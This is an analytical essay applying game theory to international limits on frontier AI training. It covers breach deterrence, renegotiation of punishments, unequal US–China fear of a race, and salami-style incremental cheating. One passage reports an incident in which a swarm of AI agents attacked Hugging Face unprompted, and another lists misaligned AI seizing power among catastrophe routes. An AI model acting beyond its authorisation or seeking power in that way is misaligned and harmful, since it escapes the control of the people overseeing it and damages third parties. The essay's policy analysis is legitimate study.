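Above 3,000, V − qL is negative, so that fear alone would keep a state from wanting to breach, even if nobody ever answered. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They argue that the race would be a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only if it believes the other will. It would not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

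The model contains a trust dilemma only when r is less than 2q. With r = 0.15, for example, the dilemma exists when L is between 3,000 and 6,000. In that range a state would not want to break the agreement but would answer a full breach by racing, so the top level is stable. When r is 0.2 or higher, any state that is too afraid to cheat would also be too afraid to answer a full breach by racing.

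Katzke and Futerman start from racing advocates' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This makes V enormous in the model, which would normally favour cheating, but they argue that the dangers grow with the advantage. A rival might go to war to stop the project, and if the builders lost control of a system that could defeat any army, their own state would be among its victims. The conclusion therefore holds only for governments that think these dangers outweigh the advantage.

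### A published model with the same weak point

The published model closest to this one is in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses a game between a leading country and a follower that have both agreed to pause frontier AI. A country can either stay paused or secretly advance at full speed, with no partial breaches. If monitors discover the advance in time, the other country decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

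In Gan's game, a country's threat to restart development is credible if it would gain more than it would lose by restarting. It would regain its share of strategic control, discounted by the chance that a catastrophe leaves nothing to control. In return, it would pay the extra cost of development and accept more risk to everything else it values. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. The country then gains 1.2 and loses 0.8 by restarting, in units Gan chose for illustration, so the threat is credible. If only the 40 per cent figure changes, Gan's formula implies that the threat stops being credible once that figure passes about 53 per cent.

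Gan also tries the much higher risks in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a 36-month pause carries a 2.3 per cent chance of catastrophe and a race carries 80 per cent. At those odds, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer even a full breach. Gan concludes that no amount of monitoring could then deter cheating, because a cheater who was caught would face no consequences.

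In that scenario the threat becomes credible again about six months into the pause, because safety research has made a race more survivable. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the agreement is workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but the two countries gain so little from the pause that they would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 5.3.

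In the worked model too, safety research would make the threat to race more believable by making AI less dangerous. Research that halved both q and r would have exactly the same effect as halving L. At L = 1,000, it would cut the largest unanswered breach from 0.50 to 0.29 and the cheater's best gain from 100 to 71.

Gan's game shows that the problem still arises in a richer setting with hidden breaches, costly monitoring and a pause that changes over time. But it is not independent evidence that real governments would behave this way, because it shares the basic logic of the worked model and, as Gan acknowledges, no data support the values it gives to survival and strategic control.

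### Permanent racing as a punishment

So far the victim has made one decision about one breach. Real agreements last for years, and a state that lets one breach pass may invite another. The standard way to study this is with a repeated game, in which the same two sides interact many times and each can respond to what the other did before.

Suppose each government receives the following payoff every year.

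| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government complies** | 3 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 4 | 1 |

These payoffs describe the same situation as the first model. With V = 300, q = 0.1, r = 0.2 and L = 1,500, a full breach in that model produces exactly these payoffs after each result is divided by 150 and 3 is added.

In any single year, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But suppose both governments comply until one breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. A government gets 3 every year if it complies, or 4 once and 1 every year after if it cheats. Which is better depends on the discount factor, the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

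If d is the discount factor, complying forever is worth 3 / (1 − d) and cheating is worth 4 + d / (1 − d). Complying is at least as good whenever d is at least 1/3, so cheating is better only for a government that gives next year less than a third of the weight it gives this year. At d = 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 13.

The rule deters small breaches even more easily. A cheater would gain 0.1 for one year from a breach of 0.1, then lose 2 in every later year because of the race. The threat is also consistent in the sense that the strategies are subgame-perfect, meaning that no player would want to abandon them alone at any point, even after somebody has cheated. However small the original breach, once each side expects the other to race, neither wants to stop alone, because it would get 0 instead of 1.

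The difficulty is that each side races only because it expects the other to. After a breach of 0.1, the victim can see that its rival is otherwise complying. If the victim tolerates this breach every year, it loses 0.3 a year. If it races forever, it loses 2 a year. Unless it believes the agreement has already collapsed, it does better to tolerate any permanent breach smaller than two-thirds, which is also the value of x* at L = 1,500. The discount factor doesn't affect this comparison, since both losses recur every year.

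The calculation also assumes that the agreement has no known final year. If both governments knew that year five was the last, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in year five. A threat to race in year five would then deter nobody in year four, since racing would happen anyway, and the same reasoning runs back to the first year. The AI Futures Project's plan, as Gan describes it, would set such a date by pausing development in 2035 and restarting it in 2040. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also recommends a fixed period, but at its end a new organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely go ahead. An ending that depends on conditions is harder to foresee, which would help the threat of racing to keep deterring cheating, though governments would need to give some weight to the chance that the ending comes soon.

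### The temptation to call off the punishment

Permanent racing has another weakness, which would remain even if the victim were willing to race. After the breach, each government gets 1 a year when it could get 3, so either could propose to forget the breach. If both expect such a proposal to succeed, a cheater expects to lose almost nothing, and the threat of permanent racing does not deter cheating.

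The economist Debraj Ray gives an example in his lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006). Two players meet twice. At the first meeting they can earn 4 each by cooperating, but either could get 5 by cheating. The second meeting has two outcomes that neither player would depart from alone, a good one worth 3 each and a bad one worth 1 each. The players might plan to settle on the good outcome if both cooperated at first, and on the bad one if anybody cheated. A cheater would then gain 1 at the first meeting and lose 2 at the second, which is enough to deter any reasonably patient player. But Ray asks, "what if we cannot turn off the conversation?" If the players can talk again before the second meeting, neither will want the bad outcome, whatever happened at the first. They will choose the good one, so a player who foresees this can cheat without expecting to be punished.

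Two governments with an AI agreement could not rule out talking after a breach, and would not want to. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents, if it ever operates, would make those talks easier. It might prevent a misunderstanding from starting a race, and it would also make a genuine violation easier to forgive.

Two pairs of economists independently developed the theory in the late 1980s. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) doubted that players would carry out punishments that hurt them both, because a cheater might propose to overlook the offence and keep cooperating. They called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and no situation that could arise under it is better for both players than another that could. Permanent racing as a punishment fails this test because the plan includes both years of 3 each and years of 1 each,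 so players stuck with 1 each could agree to return to the part that gives them 3.

A plan in which both states always race passes the weak test, because it contains no better situation to return to. Farrell and Maskin therefore added a strong version, which also requires that no situation in the plan be worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium that meets the strong version. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, arrived at the same weak test under the name "internal consistency" and strengthened it in a way that ensures a solution always exists. According to Farrell and Maskin, Bernheim and Ray found that some intermediate discount factors allow only cyclic behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under those conditions, an agreement would not settle into steady restraint.

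Cooperation is still possible. Under Farrell and Maskin's main theorem, patient players can sustain it if there is a suitable punishment for each of them. The punishment must leave the offender worse off than cooperation would, even if the offender responds as well as it can, and must leave the other player at least as well off as cooperation would. The injured player then has no reason to forgive. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter.

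The yearly game above, which is Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, is simple enough to check without the theorem. Suppose that after a breach the cheater complies for one year while the victim races, and then both return to restraint. The victim gets 4 that year, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving, and the cheater gets 0. If the cheater refused and raced too, it would get 1 that year but face the same punishment the next year, when it would otherwise get 3. Accepting the punishment is at least as good for the cheater whenever the discount factor is at least 1/3.

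That is also the threshold for permanent racing, so the requirement does not raise it here. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved the general point for patient players by constructing punishments that always benefit the punisher. In a reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) confirmed that renegotiation does not narrow the range of discount factors that can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, contrary to a claim in early versions of their notes. They also warned that in most other games it restricts what players can achieve.

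A punishment for breaking an AI agreement should hurt the violator rather than the victim, perhaps through compensation or a penalty that ends after a set time. Having the victim race alone would do this only while the victim gains from it. In the first model, this requires V to exceed qL, the same condition that makes cheating tempting. A victim that fears its own frontier models would find even this punishment unpleasant to carry out.

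Not all theorists accept that forgiveness is as easy as this literature assumes. Farrell and Maskin describe an argument by Geir Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to the original rules. A victim could then pretend to forgive, cheat, and invoke the original rules to escape punishment. A cheater that foresaw this would distrust any offer to call off the punishment. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls finding a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation a longstanding challenge, so no single test of this kind should be treated as conclusive about a real treaty.

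A shared wish to cancel a punishment is different from the victim's reluctance to race. A reluctant victim decides alone. It compares 40 with 200 and does not race, and the cheater can make the same comparison beforehand. A joint decision to cancel requires both governments to stop racing at roughly the same time, and each must trust the other to do it. This can happen even after a breach so large that the victim did race.

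The two problems may therefore need different solutions. A law that forced the victim to race after any breach would overcome its reluctance, but the two governments could still agree to repeal or ignore it. Distrust makes a joint cancellation harder but doesn't make a reluctant victim more willing to race. After a large secret breach, the victim has good reason to doubt the cheater's promises, so a race might be hard to stop even if both sides wanted to. After a small breach, the victim has much less to forgive, and the race is unlikely to have begun.

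### The assumptions that do the work

The first model rests on eight assumptions.

1. The victim can only tolerate the breach or race.
2. Racing costs the same whatever the size of the breach.
3. Racing fully restores the victim's position.
4. The costs of tolerating a breach grow in proportion to its size.
5. V does not depend on L.
6. Both sides have the same V, L, q and r, and both know it.
7. The victim finds out about the breach, and its size, in time to respond.
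8. Each government acts as a single decision-maker that minimises its expected loss.

The unanswered range exists mainly because of assumptions 1 and 2. A small breach does little harm, and the only available punishment has a large fixed cost, so some breaches must be too small to punish. A response that grew with the offence, such as matching or a graduated sanction, would remove this range. Assumptions 3 and 4 and the size of r affect its width, as the next table shows for L = 1,000.

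| Change to the model | Largest unanswered breach (x*) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 |
| The victim's loss of position grows with the square of x | 0.67 |
| The victim's loss of position grows with the square root of x | 0.32 |
| Racing recovers only half of the lost position | 0.80 |
| Two racers are no more dangerous than one (r = 0.1) | 0.25 |
| Two racers are four times as dangerous as one (r = 0.4) | 1.00 |

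Whether racing would restore the victim's position depends heavily on timing. In Gan's model, both countries' computing power keeps growing during a pause while their AI systems stand still. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it cheated after two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months. The later a full breach comes, the less time the victim has to notice it and restart, so a threat to resume racing that was workable at first might stop working even if nobody cheated. Small breaches are less of a problem here because they take longer to add up to a lead.

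The paradox relies on the assumption that V does not depend on L, so that a government can become more afraid of catastrophe without becoming more afraid of falling behind. But many of the reasons for thinking AI dangerous are also reasons for thinking it powerful, and a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will fear falling behind. If V is always 0.3 times L, then x* is 0.5 at every level of fear, and the paradox in its strict form disappears.

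Small breaches would still be safe in that case, and they would be more tempting. At L = 3,000 the cheater could gain 300 from its best breach, compared with nothing in the original table. More fear would no longer widen the range of breaches that go unanswered, but it would make every breach in that range more valuable.

Whether V rises with L probably depends on what governments fear. If they fear that nobody will be able to control the most capable systems, a lead is worth less to a rival, because the rival could not use the systems it was building. L would then rise much faster than V, as in the original table. If they fear what a rival would do with systems that work, V and L would rise together.

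The other assumptions are easier to relax. Rivals may well hold unequal beliefs about the danger, and each side's threshold would depend on its own fear. If the victim might never find out about a breach, cheating is safer than the table suggests, whatever the victim's resolve. In Gan's main example, monitors at the start of the pause need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time to make cheating unprofitable, assuming the victim would race once it knew.

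## Whether both sides fear a race, and fear it equally

In the worked model, both states suffer the same loss, L, from a catastrophe, and each knows the other's loss. Snyder's argument about Europe depends on a similar condition, since an aggressor can count on the defender's restraint only if it knows that the defender is afraid. Real governments may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and neither can be sure what the other believes.

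### Why AI catastrophe is harder to agree on than nuclear war

Governments know that nuclear weapons work because two of them destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American and Soviet leaders could both estimate what a warhead would do to a city. Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay summarising a game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues, contrasts this with superintelligence. Engineers could test a bomb and measure its yield, but nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins or predict how a system past that point would behave.

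The closest thing to a demonstration of the danger came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, but concedes that nobody was hurt in the July attack and that the economic damage was minimal. Depending on how worried it is, a government can treat the incident as a near miss or as a security failure at one company.

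Two governments might also agree that losing control of AI would be a disaster but disagree about how likely a race is to cause it. This disagreement requires no new term in the model, because a low L can describe a government that thinks a catastrophe unlikely as well as one that thinks it would be mild.

The two sides do not have to fear the same catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways that AI could cause harm comparable to 100 million deaths:

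- Misaligned AI seizes power.
- Somebody uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival's project.
- Repeated disruptions add up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand over control until they cannot take it back.

They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If a government gave each an independent chance of only 4 per cent, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. But some of these dangers come from the rival, which complicates a shared fear of racing, because a government that mainly fears domination by the other side has reason to win a race as well as to avoid one.

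### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman avoid the dispute about probabilities by granting the claim, made by advocates of racing, that AI would bring a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational and understand what is at stake. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect three dangers.

The first danger of a race is war. If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. The United States could escape this danger only if China had not noticed the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it might win. If China had not noticed the stakes, the United States would have nobody to race against. The project would be unlikely to stay secret because it would need so much construction and electricity, and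 even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Loss of control is the next danger. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very suddenly, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. But sudden improvement also leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI.

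Finally, whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, read to fit their definition of a trust dilemma, gives each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that complies alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to comply if it thinks the chance of its rival complying is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

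The paper also gives an example that points the other way. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, China has a 20 per cent chance of building it, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. If the United States counts the two outcomes as equally bad, it will race, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

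The result depends on the estimated 20 per cent chance of a Chinese project and on treating loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. If inspections reduced that chance to below 10 per cent, holding back would be the better choice. It would also be better at 20 per cent if the United States considered loss of control more than about 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, assuming that a Chinese project carried the same 10 per cent risk of loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not make this second calculation, but it shows that the result is sensitive to a comparison between extinction and defeat that no evidence can settle.

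An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing already favour racing because they are in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other getting it first even more. It argues that no company would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a government might if the alternative were losing its sovereignty. Because the whole world shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize, the essay concludes that the rational course is to ignore the risk.

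That last step is a mistake, because a state whose own people would die bears its full loss no matter how many foreigners also die. The rest of the argument is harder to dismiss, since governments have often accepted terrible risks to avoid subjugation. But it assumes that the rival will race whatever happens, and a verified training limit would be meant to change that expectation.

In the worked model, a government in the suicide region has a very large V. If it considers being left behind as bad as a catastrophe (V = L), the largest breach it will leave unanswered is about 0.18 at every level of fear, compared with 0.50 at L = 1,000 in the original example. Its threat to race is therefore fairly credible. But the best gain from cheating at L = 1,000 also rises, from 100 to 164.

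Governments in this position may be overestimating V. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Nobody could test a disarming strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or change how it delivered its weapons. A nuclear-armed state that fell far behind in AI would still be too dangerous to invade.

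If Fearon convinced both governments and V fell from 300 to 150 at L = 1,000, the largest unanswered breach would grow from 0.50 to 0.80, but the cheater's gain would fall from 100 to 40. Fearing a loss less would make cheating safer but less worthwhile. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right, so Fearon's argument would help only if leaders accepted it.

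*The Manhattan Trap* also mostly does not address small breaches. It proposes a treaty on superintelligence projects alone, because Katzke and Futerman think nobody could enforce one on AI in general, and in its game a state can only comply or race. A state that would never attempt superintelligence might still want slightly better models than its rival's. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of war may be "enforcement enough", but nobody would expect a war over a training run 10% above the limit.

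### What laboratories and governments say and do

The heads of the leading American laboratories now talk as if L were high. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman warned that humans could lose control of AI and that one person or company could gain too much power.

Anthropic's fears have since led it to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and to stop general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial, since American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. The delay set the United States back much less than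 it did Anthropic, because other American companies carried on. Google, for example, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Amodei is also afraid of losing. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction, arguing that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger but does not demonstrate it. Bauschard also argues that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it. In the model's terms, Bauschard thinks fear of the technology should reduce V, while Amodei's essays raise L and V together.

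However, governments, not the laboratories, would decide how to answer a breach, so their fear is the one that matters. Trump has called warnings about AI safety a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*). Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). In November he said AI "may be too super", which suggests some concern, but he has not accepted any limit because of it.

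Xi's public language is more cautious. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But a government gives up little by calling for human control, and Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* concludes that each country wants to move faster than the other.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, infers China's beliefs from its strategy. China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that its models will trail until then. It hopes to win by using AI better in factories, robots and weapons. The post argues that a government that believed in superintelligence would not be so relaxed about trailing by a year or two. This is reasonable but not strong evidence, because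 China cannot quickly make up for its shortage of advanced chips, and a frightened government with no better option might behave similarly.

Neither government has shown that it fears a race nearly as much as the model assumes. The essay on Roussel and colleagues' work likewise treats current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain from racing. It describes fear as rising, but much of its evidence is open letters and polls from 2023.

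This does not rule out the paradox, since governments that do not fear a race have little reason to agree to a training limit and would sign one only after at least one of them had changed its mind. The other might still think the danger exaggerated but, if it were behind, welcome a limit that held the leader back. An agreement might therefore begin with only one side fearing a race.

### When one side is more afraid than the other

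When the two sides fear a race unequally, the victim's L determines how large a breach goes unanswered, and the cheater's L determines how much that breach is worth to the cheater. The table compares a worried government (L = 2,000) with a sceptical one (L = 500), keeping V = 300, q = 0.1 and r = 0.2.

| Cheater | Victim | Largest unanswered breach | Cheater's gain | Chance of a race that would cancel the gain |
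|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Worried | 0.80 | 200 | 67% |
| Sceptical | Sceptical | 0.29 | 71 | 42% |
| Worried | Worried | 0.80 | 80 | 17% |
| Worried | Sceptical | 0.29 | 29 | 7% |

The sceptical government gains far more by cheating a worried rival than either government would gain by cheating one like itself, because the rival will not race and the sceptical government has little fear of what it is building. It would keep cheating even if it thought a race more likely than not. The worried government would gain little by cheating the sceptical one, and a 7 per cent chance of a race would be enough to deter it.

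If one government takes AI risk more seriously than the other, its rival can exploit that. Even if the two agree on every fact about what happened, only the less worried one might be able to break the deal safely.

A worried government would therefore like to seem sceptical. Suppose it convinces its sceptical rival that its own L is 500 rather than 2,000. The rival then expects it to race over any breach above 0.29, so it limits its breach to 0.29. The worried government loses 143 instead of 400, and the rival gains 71 instead of 200. Pretending carries no penalty in this calculation, and it works as long as the rival never tests it.

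A leader who publicly dismisses the danger of AI may mean it, or may be hiding fear because admitting it would invite cheating. Nothing in the reporting shows that Trump or Xi is more afraid than he says, and the simplest reading of Trump's remarks is that he means them. But if a training limit were in force, each government would have a reason to play down the danger, so neither could take the other's words at face value.

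During negotiations, a government that wants its rival to slow down has reason to exaggerate the danger. The Chinese press already suspects the American laboratories of something similar. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

A government that plays down its fear also damages trust, because it looks more tempted to cheat. If L is 2,000, its net gain from a breach would be 100 for each full unit, but a rival that believed L was 500 would estimate the gain at 250. The rival might then demand more inspections or decide to cheat first. A government benefits from showing its fear before signing and hiding it afterwards, but it cannot easily do both with the same rival.

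Mistakes in the other direction could start a race. If a sceptical government mistook an equally sceptical rival for a worried one, it would commit a breach of 0.8 and expect the rival to tolerate it. The rival would lose 280 by tolerating the breach but only 100 by racing, so it would race, leaving both worse off than if they had complied. Soft public language about human control could encourage this mistake if the government using it was less afraid than it sounded.

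Actions that put an actor at a disadvantage are better evidence of its beliefs than statements are. Anthropic's delay is some evidence of what its leaders believe for this reason. A government could show that it fears a race by restricting its own laboratories before any treaty required it. That would help establish trust and show its rival how much cheating it was likely to tolerate.

### Whether a leader can tolerate more cheating

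The United States and China also start from different positions. An analysis published by the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. The research institute Epoch AI found an average gap of about seven months, based on public release dates. The ChinaTalk analyst thinks the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

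By the same account, China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to learn from. The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead by distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one.

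A country with this large a lead might seem able to ignore small cheating. If America stopped at the limit and a hidden Chinese programme advanced at full speed, China would need seven months to catch up, by Epoch's figure. At a tenth of that speed, it would need almost six years. Overtaking America would also be harder than catching up, because China would have no newer American models to copy.

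Those six years are probably too long an estimate. A programme with a tenth of the computing power would progress at more than a tenth of the speed because, as ChinaTalk's analyst notes, each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last. For the same reason, a modest hidden cluster would be more useful than its size suggests.

The leader's larger chip supply also makes it more willing to race, because it can expect to come out further ahead, which offsets some of the danger. The next table shows how large a breach the leader would tolerate when L = 1,000. In the rows with a cushion, the leader loses half as much position from a breach as before (V = 150). In the rows where it expects to win, racing improves its relative position by 100.

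| The leader's situation | Largest breach it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|
| Same position as the follower | 0.50 |
| It has a cushion | 0.80 |
| It expects to win a race | 0.25 |
| It has a cushion and expects to win a race | 0.40 |

The leader's cushion makes it more patient, but its expectation of winning makes it less patient, and nobody has measured the figures that determine which effect is stronger. If the leader expected to gain 200 or more from a race, it would have no reason to sign an agreement. A president who believes that whoever gets superintelligence first wins may well expect that much.

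The follower is in a weaker position when the leader cheats. If a race would leave the follower 100 worse off, its total loss from racing is 300 and it will tolerate breaches up to 0.75. It might hope to copy what the leader built, as Chinese laboratories do now, but copying a secret model that was never released would be much harder. So the state with more computing power could probably get away with more cheating. In South Asia, by contrast, the weaker state commits the small aggression.

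A lead in AI makes a government more tolerant of small breaches only if the government feels secure in that lead. Qian argues that American anxiety about China is more psychological than technical, and that people in Washington draw their impressions from figures with little bearing on frontier AI. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and the real constraint on Chinese laboratories is the supply of advanced chips and memory. A government that saw every new power station as a sign of defeat would treat a small breach as the start of something larger. Its rival would then be wrong to expect it to tolerate the breach, even if its lead were large.

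The same anxiety makes an agreement less likely. The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that the United States could slow down and still keep much of its lead, since Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. But Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down, and Qian notes that one obvious way to widen it is to push American AI forward. A government that waited for a comfortable lead before accepting a limit would be racing in the meantime.

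## How small breaches add up

In the worked model, the victim answers a breach only if it is larger than x*, the upper edge of the unanswered range. A cheater that wants more than x* can take it in steps, each too small to provoke an answer, and hope that the victim never adds them up. How far this slicing can go depends on what the victim counts, what each step leaves behind and how sure the victim is of the facts.

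### Salami tactics

Schelling gives the classic account in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He calls the method salami tactics and illustrates it with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts both feet in, which barely breaks the rule. When nobody objects, the child stands up, starts to wade, and goes a little deeper while arguing that it all averages out. Eventually the parent is only asking the child not to swim out of sight.

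Schelling thought most commitments are vague at the edges, some on purpose and others because nobody can define them in every detail. No government would start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wandered over its border, so every government will overlook some level of trespass, and nobody knows exactly how much. A rival can therefore probe. If it meets resistance, it says the trespass was an accident. Otherwise it goes a little further next time, with the earlier trespass as a precedent. Schelling wrote that small violations of a truce can grow this way without any one of them being large enough to provoke a response.

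An unanswered breach also changes what the cheater expects. Schelling illustrates this with a deliberately absurd case in which the United States lets the Soviet Union take California and then goes to war over Texas. The Soviets could fairly complain that the Americans had misled them, since letting them take California had given them every reason to think they could take Texas too. Likewise, a government that overlooks a training run a tenth over the limit gives its rival some reason to think it can safely go another tenth over.

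Salami slicing sometimes fails, as it did for the Soviet Union in Cuba. In Schelling's account, it worked there for a long time, until Moscow went further than the United States would tolerate. He suspected that the Korean War, too, may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too small to bring an American response. He argues that a state can make up for a vague commitment with a reputation for occasionally overreacting. If it cannot lay a reliable tripwire around every detail, a "booby trap" placed at random may do nearly as well, he suggests.

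A small chance that a breach would start an AI race could deter a state that dreads one. The 9 per cent chance worked out earlier is enough to cancel the gain from a breach of 0.1. But on one occasion in eleven, the victim would have to start a race that harmed it five times as much as the breach, and a rival might doubt that it would do so.

### What the victim counts

In the worked model's original numbers, x* is 0.5. If the cheater adds a step of 0.05 every month, each step causes the victim a loss of 20, while racing would cause it a loss of 200. A victim that judges only the newest step therefore never responds, and after 20 months its rival is racing at full speed while the victim still keeps to the agreement. A victim that adds the steps together sees its loss grow by 20 a month and starts racing in month 10, when the loss reaches 200.

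The gains may also compound. If better models help the cheater do AI research, each month's gains increase the next month's. In the last column of the table, the running total grows by a tenth each month before the cheater adds another 0.05.

| Month | Total breach, steps simply added | Total breach, earlier gains compounding at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
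| 8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With compounding, the total passes x* in month 8, and a full breach takes 12 months instead of 20. The 10 per cent is an invented figure, and a follower's later steps could instead be worth less than its first ones. In Gan's main example, a follower gets about 81 per cent of its early progress by learning from the leader, and that help fades as the gap closes.

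Slicing gains the cheater nothing if the victim counts the total, because the cheater would still have to stop just short of 0.5, as it would with a single breach. Slicing widens the unanswered range only if the victim loses count, which can happen innocently. New officials may treat the situation they inherit as normal, or compare each reported violation with the previous report instead of the original limit. If the victim remembers only the last 24 months, a cheater that adds a little less than 0.021 a month keeps the remembered total below 0.5 indefinitely and reaches a full breach in about four years.

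Past losses should affect the victim's decision only if racing would win them back. In the model, racing would win back everything the victim had lost, so it makes sense to count the total. If racing could recover only the latest month's losses, the earlier ones would be gone whatever the victim did, and the victim would be right to compare 20 with 200 every month and never race.

Even a victim that keeps an accurate count has a reason to wait. By month 3 it has lost 60, but the cheater might stop there, and the victim would lose 200 by racing whether it started in month 3 or month 10. In the model, waiting is better until the victim's losses reach x*, but only because the model assumes that a late response works as well as an early one.

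### What a breach leaves behind

It is often reasonable to assume that border skirmishes don't add up. When a patrol crosses the line, exchanges fire and goes home, the next patrol starts from the same place. Even at Kargil, where Pakistani forces tried to stay, India could drive them out and restore the line.

A breach of a training limit leaves the cheater with a model, or with knowledge of how to build one. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He judges four to be reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. His ratings concern control over AI worldwide. The table applies them to breaches by one state, which Barnett does not do.

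| Breach | What it leaves behind | Barnett's rating of the nearest development |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with monitoring equipment | Distrust, which better equipment might repair | Reversible |
| Keeping undeclared chips | Hardware that the cheater could still hand over | Difficult |
| Doing forbidden research | Training methods that nobody can unlearn | Almost impossible |
| Training a catastrophically dangerous model | A model whose deletion nobody can verify | Almost impossible |

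Deletion is hard to verify partly because models are easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of the largest openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies.

The last row applies only to dangerous models. A training run slightly over the limit would probably produce a model close to what the limit allows, and it might not matter if that model survived. But Barnett stresses that nobody knows how to recognise the dangerous point in advance, and that governments may learn where it was only after passing it. A state facing a series of small breaches would therefore have trouble telling which one was important.

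Barnett counts weak enforcement among the reversible problems. A government that has let breaches pass can decide at any time to stop tolerating them. But its rival will still have any models it trained and anything it learned in the meantime, so the government will find it easier to resume enforcement than to regain its position.

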